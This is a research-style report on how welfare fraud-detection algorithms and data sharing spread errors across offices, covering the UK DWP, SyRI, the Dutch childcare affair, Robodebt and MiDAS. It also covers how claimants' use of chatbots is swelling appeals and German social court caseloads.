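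DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomly selected control group. The share of honest people among those it delays also depends on how common fraud is. For example, if 2% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, 6% of the requests the model flagged would be, and 94 of every 100 people it delayed would be honest. The median delay was one day.

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. DWP said the results raised no immediate concerns of unfair treatment.

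The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a fuller assessment in July 2025. For each group, the department compared how often the model referred requests with how often caseworkers then confirmed fraud. The model over-referred people aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals. The National Audit Office names both groups in its account of the assessment but does not say how large the excess was. DWP conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for these groups, but concluded that using it remained reasonable and proportionate.

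DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects. It analyses a characteristic only if it has data for at least 70% of people, and too few of the referred claimants had filled in its optional equality questionnaire. The lack of a finding on disability in 2025 is therefore no evidence that the disparity reported a year earlier had gone away.

The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality, sought assurances from DWP and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Age is the only protected characteristic that DWP feeds into the model. But Amsterdam's first model was biased by nationality even though it did not use ethnic background, so DWP's choice of inputs can't show whether its model discriminates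 by nationality.

### Where the 21% comes from

DWP also reviews claims already in payment through its Targeted Case Review programme. Agents ask the claimant for evidence and then interview her by phone. She has two weeks to provide the evidence and may lose her payment if she misses the deadline. Until now, DWP has selected most cases using simple rules and some at random.

In November 2026 DWP confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help select cases for Universal Credit reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* also reports a criticism from the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors. DWP replied that its staff would make every decision, that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion, and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey,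 said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

The 21% appears to come from DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which counts 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600 found something incorrect. The figure is accurate, but it was 20 months old when it appeared in the report on the AI trial, and it includes claimants whom DWP had underpaid. It is also an average over three years in which the rate fell from 32% to 24% and then to 20%, while the programme grew from 24,000 reviews a year to 924,000.

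DWP's targeted reviews found errors in 21% of cases, compared with 24% in the random sample it checks for its annual fraud and error statistics. This makes the targeting look worse than chance, but DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare, because the annual sample counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for large ones. DWP claimed in its equality analysis that targeting raises the share of reviews that find an error by about 12 percentage points. If so, the programme's randomly chosen reviews must find errors in only about one claim in ten, less than half the rate in the annual sample. Because these baselines differ so much, neither comparison shows how well the programme selects claims.

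None of this changes the position of the about 906,000 claimants whose reviews found nothing. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review, and concludes that their accounts raise significant questions about fair process. The number of correct claims that DWP suspended during a review would be a better indicator of wrongful refusals than the 21%.

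IBTimes UK does not report what data the new model learned from. It was probably trained on past reviews, most of which DWP's rules selected. The randomly chosen reviews would be the safest to train on. The model now on trial may be the one for detecting errors in Universal Credit claims that the National Audit Office described as in development in 2025.

### The same people, elsewhere and in later years

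The Dutch and British cases compare as follows:

| System | Did past investigations supply the training data? | Was there a random sample to compare against? | Did anyone check whether the same people were flagged elsewhere or in later years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, 2017–2021 | Yes, including those the model had triggered | Yes, but the journalists could not tell who was in it | Not reported |
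| Amsterdam's Smart Check, 2023 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| UK advances model, since 2022 | Yes, with past claims and fraud referrals | Yes, a control group | Not reported |
| UK Targeted Case Review, current rules | Not a trained model; DWP bases the rules on data analysis | Yes, some reviews and the annual sample | Not reported |
| UK Targeted Case Review, 2026 trial | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

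The last column matters most for emergent harm. Rotterdam investigated about 1,000 high scorers a year. Over four years, that could mean 1,000 people investigated four times each or 4,000 people investigated once, depending on whether the model kept picking the same people. An audit of any single year would find the same number of investigations and the same accuracy in both cases. Laufer's simulated risk scores would likewise have passed a test at a single moment.

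Audits also tend to come late. Rotterdam had suspended its model before the journalists obtained it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 algorithms that had met with public opposition. Their owners had abandoned 24 of them, mostly after putting them into use. Amsterdam, unusually, stopped at the pilot stage, and could do so because it kept testing after the model went live.

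An audit of one agency can also understate how far a mistake reaches. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities spent two decades calculating fraud risk with the same software, a spreadsheet and a script. Someone whose traits wrongly produced a high score in one town could move to another that used the software and get the same score. Auditors in each town would have seen one mistaken flag, and would have had to compare towns to learn that both had made the same mistake about the same person.

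In the UK, the advances model and the four models that DWP was developing in 2025 all concern Universal Credit claimants. Three of those four look for undeclared self-employed earnings, savings or a live-in partner. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains that refusing an advance does not automatically lead DWP to refuse the claim itself, which limits one way a flag could spread. Several models could still flag the same person independently. For example, one model might flag a cleaner who shares a flat with her sister's household for hiding a partner, and another might flag her for hiding income. Each model could pass its own fairness test, because such tests count flags and not the people flagged by several models.

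The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) would need to link its records to find people flagged by more than one model. DWP told the National Audit Office that staff cannot yet see everything it holds on a claimant at once, and that it is building an application to let them. It also pointed to Denmark, which has around 100 machine-learning models for tackling fraud and first spent three to four years making its data compatible. Linked records would let auditors count how often the models flag the same person, but they could also let caseworkers see earlier flags while deciding a new claim.

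## Official inquiries into failures that spread

Auditors usually examine one model at a time, but parliaments, courts and royal commissions can demand documents from several offices and ask who knew what. Their reports therefore sometimes trace a mistake beyond the office that made it. Four failures in benefit administration have records of this kind: the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the Dutch system SyRI, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS. None involved AI agents. The software ranged from a trained scoring model to a formula that divided annual income by 26, so these cases can show how errors pass between offices but not how AI agents would handle those errors.

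Official inquiries can't show how often errors spread, because governments open them after disasters and don't investigate wrong flags that caseworkers quickly clear.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance from the benefits branch of the tax authority, which pays in advance and checks afterwards. In 2013, after reports that gangs had collected Dutch allowances for people living in Bulgaria, the authority formed a team to look for organised fraud. The team concentrated on childminding agencies. If it distrusted an agency, officials could stop the allowance of every parent who used it and leave each one to prove entitlement. In 2017, the National Ombudsman examined one such case, involving 232 families, and judged the treatment disproportionately harsh.

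An all-or-nothing rule made the consequences far worse. If a mother received €10,000 for a year in which she had to contribute €1,000 herself, and she could prove paying only €800 of it, the authority would reclaim the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

The parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. The report blamed the tax authority, ministers, the administrative courts, and parliament, which had passed a law that made little allowance for hardship. The cabinet resigned the following month.

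A scoring model played a smaller part than many accounts suggest. The tax authority fitted it to past applications and used it to choose which applications staff should check by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an input, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported a year later that staff who received a high-scoring application did not learn what had raised the score.

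Official findings support the charge of discrimination in the familiar account given by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, but not the rest of it as stated. In that account, a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families and treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as risk factors. However, many families came under suspicion because human investigators distrusted their childminding agency. The nationality input recorded whether someone was Dutch, while dual nationality appears in the regulator's findings mainly as data that the authority had kept on some 1.4 million people without needing it. The official figures have also changed, from early estimates of around 26,000 parents to the roughly 40,000 since recognised by the compensation scheme, but neither is a count of the people the model selected.

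The tax authority's fraud register, FSV, is more relevant to the welfare scenario than the model. Officials recorded signs of possible fraud in FSV from 2013 until the authority shut it down in February 2020, and it came to list about 270,000 people. The Data Protection Authority reported in 2021 that many entries rested on suspicion rather than proof. People did not know they were in the register, and an entry could stay there after an investigation found nothing.

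Staff in many parts of the tax authority could consult FSV, and officials also passed information from it to other public bodies. This sharing is the closest documented match for the stage of the scenario in which a second office receives a flag without the evidence behind it. The clearest effects were inside the tax authority, where an entry could lead to extra checks or the refusal of help with debts. Much less is known about what other bodies did with the information, and the inquiries did not measure how often officials counted a copied suspicion twice.

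Debts spread the harm further than the register did, and some families lost their homes. The tax authority deducted what a parent supposedly owed from her other allowances, such as those for rent and health insurance, so a wrongful refusal of one benefit reduced the others even though no official had reassessed her right to them. If the authority also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she could not get a payment plan suited to her income.

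Ramos and Stojmenova Duh add that more than 2,000 children went into state care. The figure is based on a Statistics Netherlands count of affected parents' children whom the authorities had placed outside the home, including some they might have placed anyway. When the statistics office compared affected families with similar ones in 2022, it did not find that the affair had raised the chance of child protection measures. But this was an average, and the debts may still have pushed individual families into crisis, so the comparison does not establish how many of the 2,000 placements the affair caused.

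### What SyRI linked, and what the court decided

SyRI is the main case study behind the welfare scenario. The best public record of it is The Hague District Court's 2020 judgment that ended it, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. Under a law in force from 2014, two or more public bodies could form an alliance and ask the minister of social affairs to link their files. Municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service and the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and pensions could take part.

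The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, education, fines, benefits and health insurance. The court said it was hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not qualify.

At the start of a project, the Information Bureau, a foundation, replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model. The state told the court that the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and disregarded anyone below a cut-off. The Bureau then restored the names of the people above the cut-off and sent their files to a ministry unit, which decided whom to report to the participating bodies as worth investigating. In one of the state's examples, a person receives social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance meant for married couples. The mismatch could result from fraud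 or from a register that nobody updated after a divorce.

Between 2008 and 2014, before the law regulated the system, joint fraud teams ran 160 projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its forerunners. After 2015 there were only five SyRI projects. Four were in Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem, and the fifth was called G.A.L.O.P. II. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in what officials called problem districts.

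It is harder to establish how many people SyRI reported, or how many of them had broken a rule. The claimants told the court that the projects had produced nothing useful, but the court did not settle the point because it considered that the state did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), SyRI appears never to have been very successful at uncovering fraud. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

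On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology for it. But the state had kept the model and its indicators secret, even from the judges, who therefore could not check its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had reported them, and the court could not see how they could defend themselves against a report.

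The court found a risk that SyRI would make links based on low income or an immigration background, and no way to check whether the safeguards removed that risk, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It refused to order the state to publish the models or destroy the data. The part of the law that lets public bodies exchange data without SyRI stayed in force. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore describe the immediate legal effects as limited and think that a more transparent system might survive a similar challenge.

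The welfare scenario draws on SyRI at almost every stage, but the judgment supports some of these uses better than others. The scenario presents it as established that residence and household size acted as proxies for vulnerable groups, whereas the court could confirm only a risk of this. The judgment better supports the scenario's claim that flags could be shared, because the law allowed reports to go to the participating bodies and, on request, to the police and public prosecutors.

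However, the same law limited how flags could be used and did not allow them to be kept permanently. No body could use a report as the sole basis for an enforcement decision. The bodies had to tell the minister within 20 months what had come of each report, and reports could stay in the register for at most two years. Officials may have ignored these limits, but the court's judgment is not evidence that they did, because the court reviewed the legislation and not individual case files.

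The agencies pooled their files and received one verdict, so SyRI also doesn't show several agencies each reaching the same verdict and becoming more confident because they agreed. An error in a register could mislead them all, but no agency changed its own assessment because of another's.

The claimants argued that a feedback loop was possible, because the law required the minister to evaluate the model using the results of investigations, all of which took place in poor districts. There were only five projects, too few to show whether the loop ever had time to take effect. The court also thought it plausible that people would be less willing to provide data if they didn't trust the state to protect their privacy, but it had no measurements of whether anyone stopped claiming benefits.

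SyRI may be prominent partly because it is easy to find. In Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), the legal scholar Van Eck points out that it was the only system of its kind in the Netherlands with its own act of parliament, and that outsiders can hardly discover what other agencies use. FSV had no such act, but it would have been a stronger precedent than SyRI because it held data on far more people and did more of what the scenario describes.

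### Robodebt's division by 26

Australia pays its working-age benefits every fortnight, and what a claimant earns in a fortnight reduces that fortnight's payment. The tax office receives only yearly totals from employers. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department that paid benefits compared these totals with what claimants had reported. When a claimant did not explain a difference, the department spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and demanded repayment.

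Suppose a shop worker earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The software divides her yearly earnings of $16,900 by 26 and treats her as having earned $650 in each fortnight on the benefit. That is $550 above the limit, so it calculates that the department overpaid her by $275 each time. Over 13 fortnights the debt comes to $3,575, although she owes nothing.

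Both offices held correct information about the claimant. The mistake arose when one office used the other's yearly total to work out her income for each fortnight, which a yearly total can't show. Before Robodebt, staff caught such cases by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes years later.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that the government demanded A$1.7 billion in supposed debts from 433,000 people. It collected about A$750 million, partly by using private debt collectors and taking people's tax refunds. Mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

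The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention the problem. The commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman when he examined the scheme in 2017.

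People who appealed often won, and from 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. These rulings did not stop the scheme because the tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases. Appealing would have risked a public ruling that applied more widely, so the department accepted its losses and kept sending notices to other people. When a claimant took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero, which left the judges nothing to decide. In November 2019, the government conceded in a second claimant's case that her debt was unlawful, and it then stopped relying on averaging.

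The department had early warning of the fault because it was losing appeals. In the welfare scenario, successful appeals don't correct the system because the agents treat them as noise. Robodebt shows that an organisation can ignore successful appeals in the same way without any software, if nobody is responsible for using one person's win to correct the same error for others.

### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

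Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' wage reports, and it could spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks of that quarter. Someone who had earned all of those wages before losing a job could appear to have worked while claiming benefits. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the claimant no longer had reason to check. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, the system could record fraud without anyone having read the file.

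The agency later reviewed about 22,400 of these fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. That rate applies only to the reviewed fraud findings, not to all the claims MiDAS handled, and some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by honest mistake. In a further group of about 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part, the reported error rate was about 44%. Human involvement seems to have helped, but it was a weak safeguard with an error rate that high, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

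Penalties made each mistake worse. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could have to repay it with a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $10,000 before interest of 12% a year. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds. The employers and tax officials who carried out the collection had no reason to ask whether a person had read the original questionnaire, because a false finding reached them as an ordinary debt, with no indication of how the agency had produced it.

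The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and repaid about $21 million in 2017. People it had accused kept seeking compensation for their other losses. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed their claim, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### Why the errors travelled faster than the corrections

| Case | What carried the error | What should have stopped it | How long correction took |
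|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Suspicion of whole agencies, FSV entries and debts | Individual checks before stopping payments, and the administrative courts | About five years from the 2014 cases to the court's change of course, and years more for compensation |
| SyRI | Linked files and risk reports | Regulators' advice and parliamentary debate before the law passed | Six years from the law to the judgment |
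| Robodebt | Yearly earnings treated as fortnightly earnings, then debts | Internal legal advice and tribunal rulings | More than four years |
| MiDAS | Quarterly wages spread over weeks, then debts and penalties | A person reading the file before a finding of fraud | Nearly two years to end the automatic findings, and nine to reach the settlement |

All four cases had a safeguard on paper. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council of State criticised the SyRI proposals, but the government largely ignored the criticism and parliament passed the law without debate. In Australia, the safeguard was legal advice, which officials left out of a cabinet paper.

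In the Dutch childcare case, two human institutions reinforced each other's judgment, which is the risk the scenario describes for AI agents. The tax authority could cite court rulings that upheld its all-or-nothing rule, while the judges largely accepted the authority's reading of the law. Each institution was confident partly because the other was, and parents faced two bodies that seemed to have reached the same conclusion independently.

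In every case except SyRI, the errors also reached people as debts, which the scenario hardly discusses. Other offices are used to treating a debt as final. They can automatically deduct it from a rent allowance or seize a tax refund, but someone has to reopen the original decision before the money can be returned. An agency that labelled its risk flags carefully but sent out unlabelled debts would still spread its mistakes.

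Public knowledge probably affects how long a harmful algorithm stays in use. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations had dropped some harmful algorithms within hours of someone discovering the harm, while others stayed in use for years. They link the difference partly to whether the public knew about an algorithm and had access to it. In their Arkansas example, software cut disabled people's hours of home care. The case took three years to resolve, and no one in the state could explain to one recipient why her hours had fallen. Claimants in Michigan and Australia could see their debts but not the calculations behind them, so each had to work out alone a problem that affected thousands.

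### Failures of policy, or of interaction?

One could extend Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's point about single agencies and argue that interaction had little to do with any of these failures. Robodebt rested on a calculation that lawyers had questioned before the scheme began. MiDAS rested on a decision to treat silence as evidence of fraud, and the Dutch tax authority reclaimed whole allowances because officials and judges read the law that way. On this view, each harm could have been predicted by examining one rule, so none of them was emergent.

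This objection seems right about where the errors came from. It also points to a cheap remedy, since requiring agencies to check the facts before stopping a payment or recording a debt would have prevented most of the damage in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. That change alone would have done more good than studying how the agencies' systems influence each other.

The objection is weaker for what happened after the first error. Policy required offices to share files and collect each other's debts, so policy and interaction are not rival explanations. In the childcare case, the officials who deducted a debt from a rent allowance were acting on another decision, not applying the all-or-nothing rule themselves. A review of rent allowances alone would have found their work correct. FSV is the strongest example, because an entry could affect someone through staff who had never seen the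 original suspicion and could not have judged it.

Even so, the inquiries don't support large parts of the scenario. They document wrong flags, flags and debts that were passed on, and shared data that misled the office receiving it. They don't establish that extra checks in one place led to more checks there, that flagged people stopped claiming, or that an agency cut a budget because people had stopped claiming. None of them counted the people whom several offices had each refused because of the same mistake. To count them for FSV, someone would have to match the register's 270,000 entries with the decisions of every body that received information from it, and compare the people listed with similar people whom the tax authority had never listed.

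## Evidence on claimants' own AI agents

Claimants in the Robodebt and MiDAS cases had no software of their own to help them respond to the state's. Today a claimant can upload a refusal letter to a chatbot and get several pages of legal argument within minutes. If many claimants send in such arguments, the office that receives them may change its procedures, and the change may hurt people who have never used a chatbot.

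Schmitz and colleagues call such a surge agentic flooding if AI agents cause it and it substantially strains the service. A surge can be quantitative, with more requests arriving, or qualitative, with each request taking longer to handle. The remedy depends on the kind of surge, because a cap on applications per person doesn't reduce the time needed to handle a 300-page appeal.

Schmitz and colleagues count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now search the web. This is a broad definition, since in 87% of their cases people used a language model to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The study found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own.

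The only evidence on claimants' own AI agents is anecdotal. In *Flood warning*, an opinion column in Computer Weekly, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an AI agent whether his home was in a fair band for council tax, the UK's local property tax. The agent told him that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and proposed next steps, but he stopped it there. He reckons that he could have appealed with one click, at a cost of about 12p.

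### Eighty-four cases from 2,288 candidates

Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries, including Brazil, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US, and 13 areas of government in each, from benefits to planning consultations. For each country and area, a language model with web search listed services that might be affected, 2,288 in all. The model then gathered evidence on each service, and a separate call to a model reviewed the result. The model's recommendation was nearly always to drop the case, and the human reviewer who made every final decision followed it 98% of the time.

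A case had to meet three criteria to be included. First, there had to be a plausible way for AI to reduce the effort or cost of making that particular request. Second, official statements or another good source had to show a change in demand consistent with this explanation; a rise in demand alone was not enough. Third, the government body itself or a reputable outside source had to attribute the change to AI. The third criterion excluded the most candidates.

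That left 84 cases in 11 countries. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources, such as newspapers and professional journals, did so in the other 26. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42.

Schmitz and colleagues list nine cases under benefits and social protection, but more than nine matter to claimants. The German courts that hear benefit disputes are listed under justice, and Brazil's disability benefit is listed under employment.

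The paper states that its data support no causal claims and no estimate of how common flooding is. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly counts, and some of the surges began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The researchers searched only for surges, so they can't compare affected services with unaffected ones. Their method also favours cases involving written text, because an official can recognise a chatbot's prose but not a short form that an agent filled in.

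Their best argument is that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently, but the officials may not have been independent. Complaints about AI-written letters are common in the press, and a manager with a backlog has reasons to repeat them. As with copied risk flags, 58 officials who had heard the explanation from one another would be weaker evidence than 58 who had each examined the letters. The invented court rulings that judges keep finding in those letters are hard to explain without chatbots. It is therefore well established that claimants use AI, but not how much this contributed to any particular surge.

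### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about income support, pensions, health insurance and other benefits. A claimant who can't wait for a judgment can file an urgent application for a provisional order. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of one such court, gives an average duration of 1.65 months for urgent cases and 13.65 months for lawsuits.

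Going to court costs a claimant very little, because there are normally no court fees, nobody needs a lawyer, and a claimant who loses does not pay the other side's costs. Judges must investigate the facts themselves, however bad the application is. But lawyers are scarce. Members of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, put the number of specialists in social law at about 1,619, compared with 11,314 in employment law. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, mentions a claimant who asked 25 lawyers to take his case and found none willing. She told the newspaper taz (*KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen*, 2026) that she could well understand why people in this position turn to AI.

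Schmitz and colleagues write that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. The 55% refers only to urgent applications in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a press release from the judges' association Neue Richter\*innenvereinigung. Ordinary lawsuits there rose by 9% (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026). Urgent applications also rose faster than ordinary lawsuits in national figures reported by the news agency dpa (WNOZ, *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen*) and in Lower Saxony's figures for 2026 (Haufe, *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe*, 2026).

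| Courts | Period | Urgent applications | Ordinary lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Germany | 2025 against 2024 | up 47%, to almost 40,000 | up 10%, to over 263,500 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2025 against 2024 | up 55% | up 9%, to 66,308 |
| Duisburg | 2025 against 2024 | up 53%, to 1,080 | up 10%, to 9,770 |
| Lower Saxony | First half of 2026 against first half of 2025 | up 106%, to 3,083 | up 21%, to 14,120 |

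Judges in Duisburg and Lower Saxony think AI is the main cause of the rise in urgent cases. They point to long texts from people without lawyers, full of general legal argument and rulings that don't exist. But Bindra notes in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* that nobody can say exactly what share of the filings AI wrote. Duisburg's report also gives evidence of another cause. Urgent applications about social assistance doubled there in 2025, and many social assistance disputes concerned helpers for children in day care, after a regional authority changed how it approves them. These disputes were mostly urgent cases, and parents would have filed some of them without a chatbot.

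The rise also starts from a low point. Urgent applications about basic income support in Duisburg fell from 1,273 in 2016 to 503 in 2024, then rose to 728. Nationally, new cases at the social courts fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), an association that represents benefit claimants and pensioners. The 2025 increase reverses at most about a fifth of that fall. VdK attributes part of the decline to people losing trust in the courts. If it is right, some of the new cases are ones that claimants should have brought earlier.

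Past case volumes are a poor guide to what a court can handle now, though. Duisburg received 12,051 new cases in 2020 and 10,850 in 2025, but its number of full-time-equivalent judge posts fell from 33.3 to 29.4, so each post had slightly more new cases in 2025.

### How one claimant's urgent application delays another's lawsuit

Judges must deal with urgent applications before ordinary lawsuits. Suppose a court spends a fifth of its judges' time on urgent applications and just keeps up with its caseload. If urgent applications double and the court gets no more judges, the time left for lawsuits falls by a quarter, and the court falls another three months behind on them every year. Claimants with strong cases who never used a chatbot also wait longer.

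This is close to an emergent harm, because each applicant is acting reasonably and the chatbot's developers did not set out to slow down the courts. Unlike in the welfare scenario, the harm comes from delays in a queue, not from a shared opinion about anyone. The chatbots also lead people to contest decisions more, whereas in the scenario they give up.

The evidence of delay in 2025 is mixed. The number of pending lawsuits in North Rhine-Westphalia grew by 4% after shrinking for four years. In Duisburg, the average lawsuit took less time than in 2024, and the Sächsisches Landessozialgericht, Saxony's higher social court, reduced its backlog despite receiving more cases. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) gives an almost unchanged duration of 0.8 months for urgent cases. Average durations can mislead because they cover only finished cases, so a lawsuit that a judge has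 put aside doesn't raise the average until it ends.

Hesse's justice minister said in November 2026 that urgent applications had risen by 76% from the same period of 2025. Jens Blüggel, who heads North Rhine-Westphalia's higher social court, put the number there at 1,600 a month and said the courts could no longer provide legal protection for everyone, according to HeadTopics' *Klageschwemme mit KI*. He was also arguing for a new fee, so he had a reason to describe the situation starkly.

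Chatbots can also harm the people who use them. The judges' association describes answers that fail to mention that people must formally register as unemployed before unemployment benefit can begin, and others that suggest an urgent court application before the person has applied to the job centre. Because many claimants use the same few chatbots, one wrong answer can mislead thousands of them in the same way. Fuchsloch adds that claimants who lose tend to blame the court rather than the chatbot, then ask the chatbot what to do next and get another letter from it.

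### Medical certificates in Brazil

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) pays a temporary benefit to insured workers who are too ill to work. Claimants can upload a doctor's certificate to an online system, Atestmed, instead of attending a medical examination. INSS received more than 1.6 million requests through Atestmed in 2023 and rejected 46% of them for not meeting its rules, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *INSS utiliza inteligência artificial para combater fraudes em atestados médicos* (2024). In January 2024, INSS introduced an AI tool that checks the doctor's name, signature and registration number, and the address from which the claimant sent the file.

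Schmitz and colleagues include this as a case of bad faith, in which some people used AI to produce false certificates and the government responded with AI that detects them. The 46% doesn't measure such fraud, since a genuine certificate with a missing detail could also break the rules. Many of the false certificates also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve AI. In 2024 CFM, the Federal Council of Medicine, complained that people could easily buy one from a website or a street seller. According to Findes' *Parecer do CFM sobre concessao de beneficios previdenciarios sem avaliacao medico pericial* (2024), CFM also held that dropping the examination had increased claims and encouraged the sellers, though a council of doctors has some interest in examinations by doctors.

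In June 2025 the government then restored part of the barrier by cutting the longest benefit that INSS could award on documents alone from 180 days to 30. The same decree raised taxes on financial transactions, so the cut was probably meant to save money. O Popular reported that the social security ministry and INSS warned of a queue for examinations that could reach 3.6 million people by the end of the year, and that the government softened the change with a transition period. Claimants with genuine illnesses and certificates would have had to join that queue too.

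### The reported rise in UK benefit appeals

Loosemore also writes in his opinion column that benefit appeals to the UK's Department for Work and Pensions have risen by over 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. He offers the figure as an example of the growing demand that Schmitz tracks on a public dashboard. He gives no yearly counts and doesn't name the benefits or the stage of appeal. UK claimants normally ask the department to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to an independent tribunal, so it is unclear which stage the figure covers. Without tribunal statistics to support it, the figure is unverified.

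Even if the number is right, it may have little to do with AI. People can appeal only against decisions, and the department has probably been making more of them as its Targeted Case Reviews have expanded. Suppose the department refuses or cuts 100,000 awards in one year and 160,000 in a later one, and a tenth of the people affected appeal each time. Appeals rise by 60%, from 10,000 to 16,000, although claimants are no more likely to appeal. A rise in appeals per adverse decision would be better evidence, especially if it were largest among people without a representative.

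### Which services are exposed

Schmitz and colleagues arrange 13 factors in a risk matrix to help governments judge their own exposure. The matrix plots how likely a surge is against how much damage it would do. A surge is more likely if capable agents are widely available, if the service accepts free text online, if applying used to take skill or patience, and if a successful application is worth a lot. The damage is greater if the service can't expand quickly, if staff must by law examine every request in full, if each successful application costs the government a lot, or if the budget depends on many entitled people not claiming.

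Urgent applications to a German social court do badly on nearly all of these. The cleaner's monthly income top-up does better because she can make only one claim at a time and the form has fixed fields. If the agency refuses her, however, her appeal can be as long as she likes. AI agents are therefore likely to strain appeals before they strain first claims, and agencies learn about their wrongful refusals through appeals.

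Schmitz and colleagues built the matrix mostly from theory and earlier surges. They did not place their 84 cases in it, so nobody knows yet how well the factors predict a surge. A government could test this by ranking its services now and comparing the ranking with the surges that follow over the next two years.

### How governments respond

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, nearly always for a single step such as sorting public comments. In 14 they added friction, making requests harder or more expensive to submit. The other common response, in 13 cases, was a small redesign, such as adding a service that checks whether a case number in a court filing is genuine.

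Adding friction, such as fees or blocks on submissions, is popular because it is quick, whereas proper redesign can take years and cutting entitlements usually requires a new law. Japan's authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation by IP address, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications, which limits how far agencies can copy these examples.

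Germany may soon charge people who challenge decisions about benefits. The presidents of the higher social courts want a €15 fee for each urgent application. The state justice ministers discussed the fee in November 2026 but did not agree on it, because it might also stop justified applications, according to taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden*. A working group is to report by February, and parliament would have to pass any fee. VdK opposes the fee and wants more staff and better technology for the courts (Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026)). One of its lawyers has suggested limiting the length of filings. Saxony's justice minister, who supports a fee, rejects page limits and would rather prescribe a structure for filings, according to *KI-Klagen überlasten Gerichte*.

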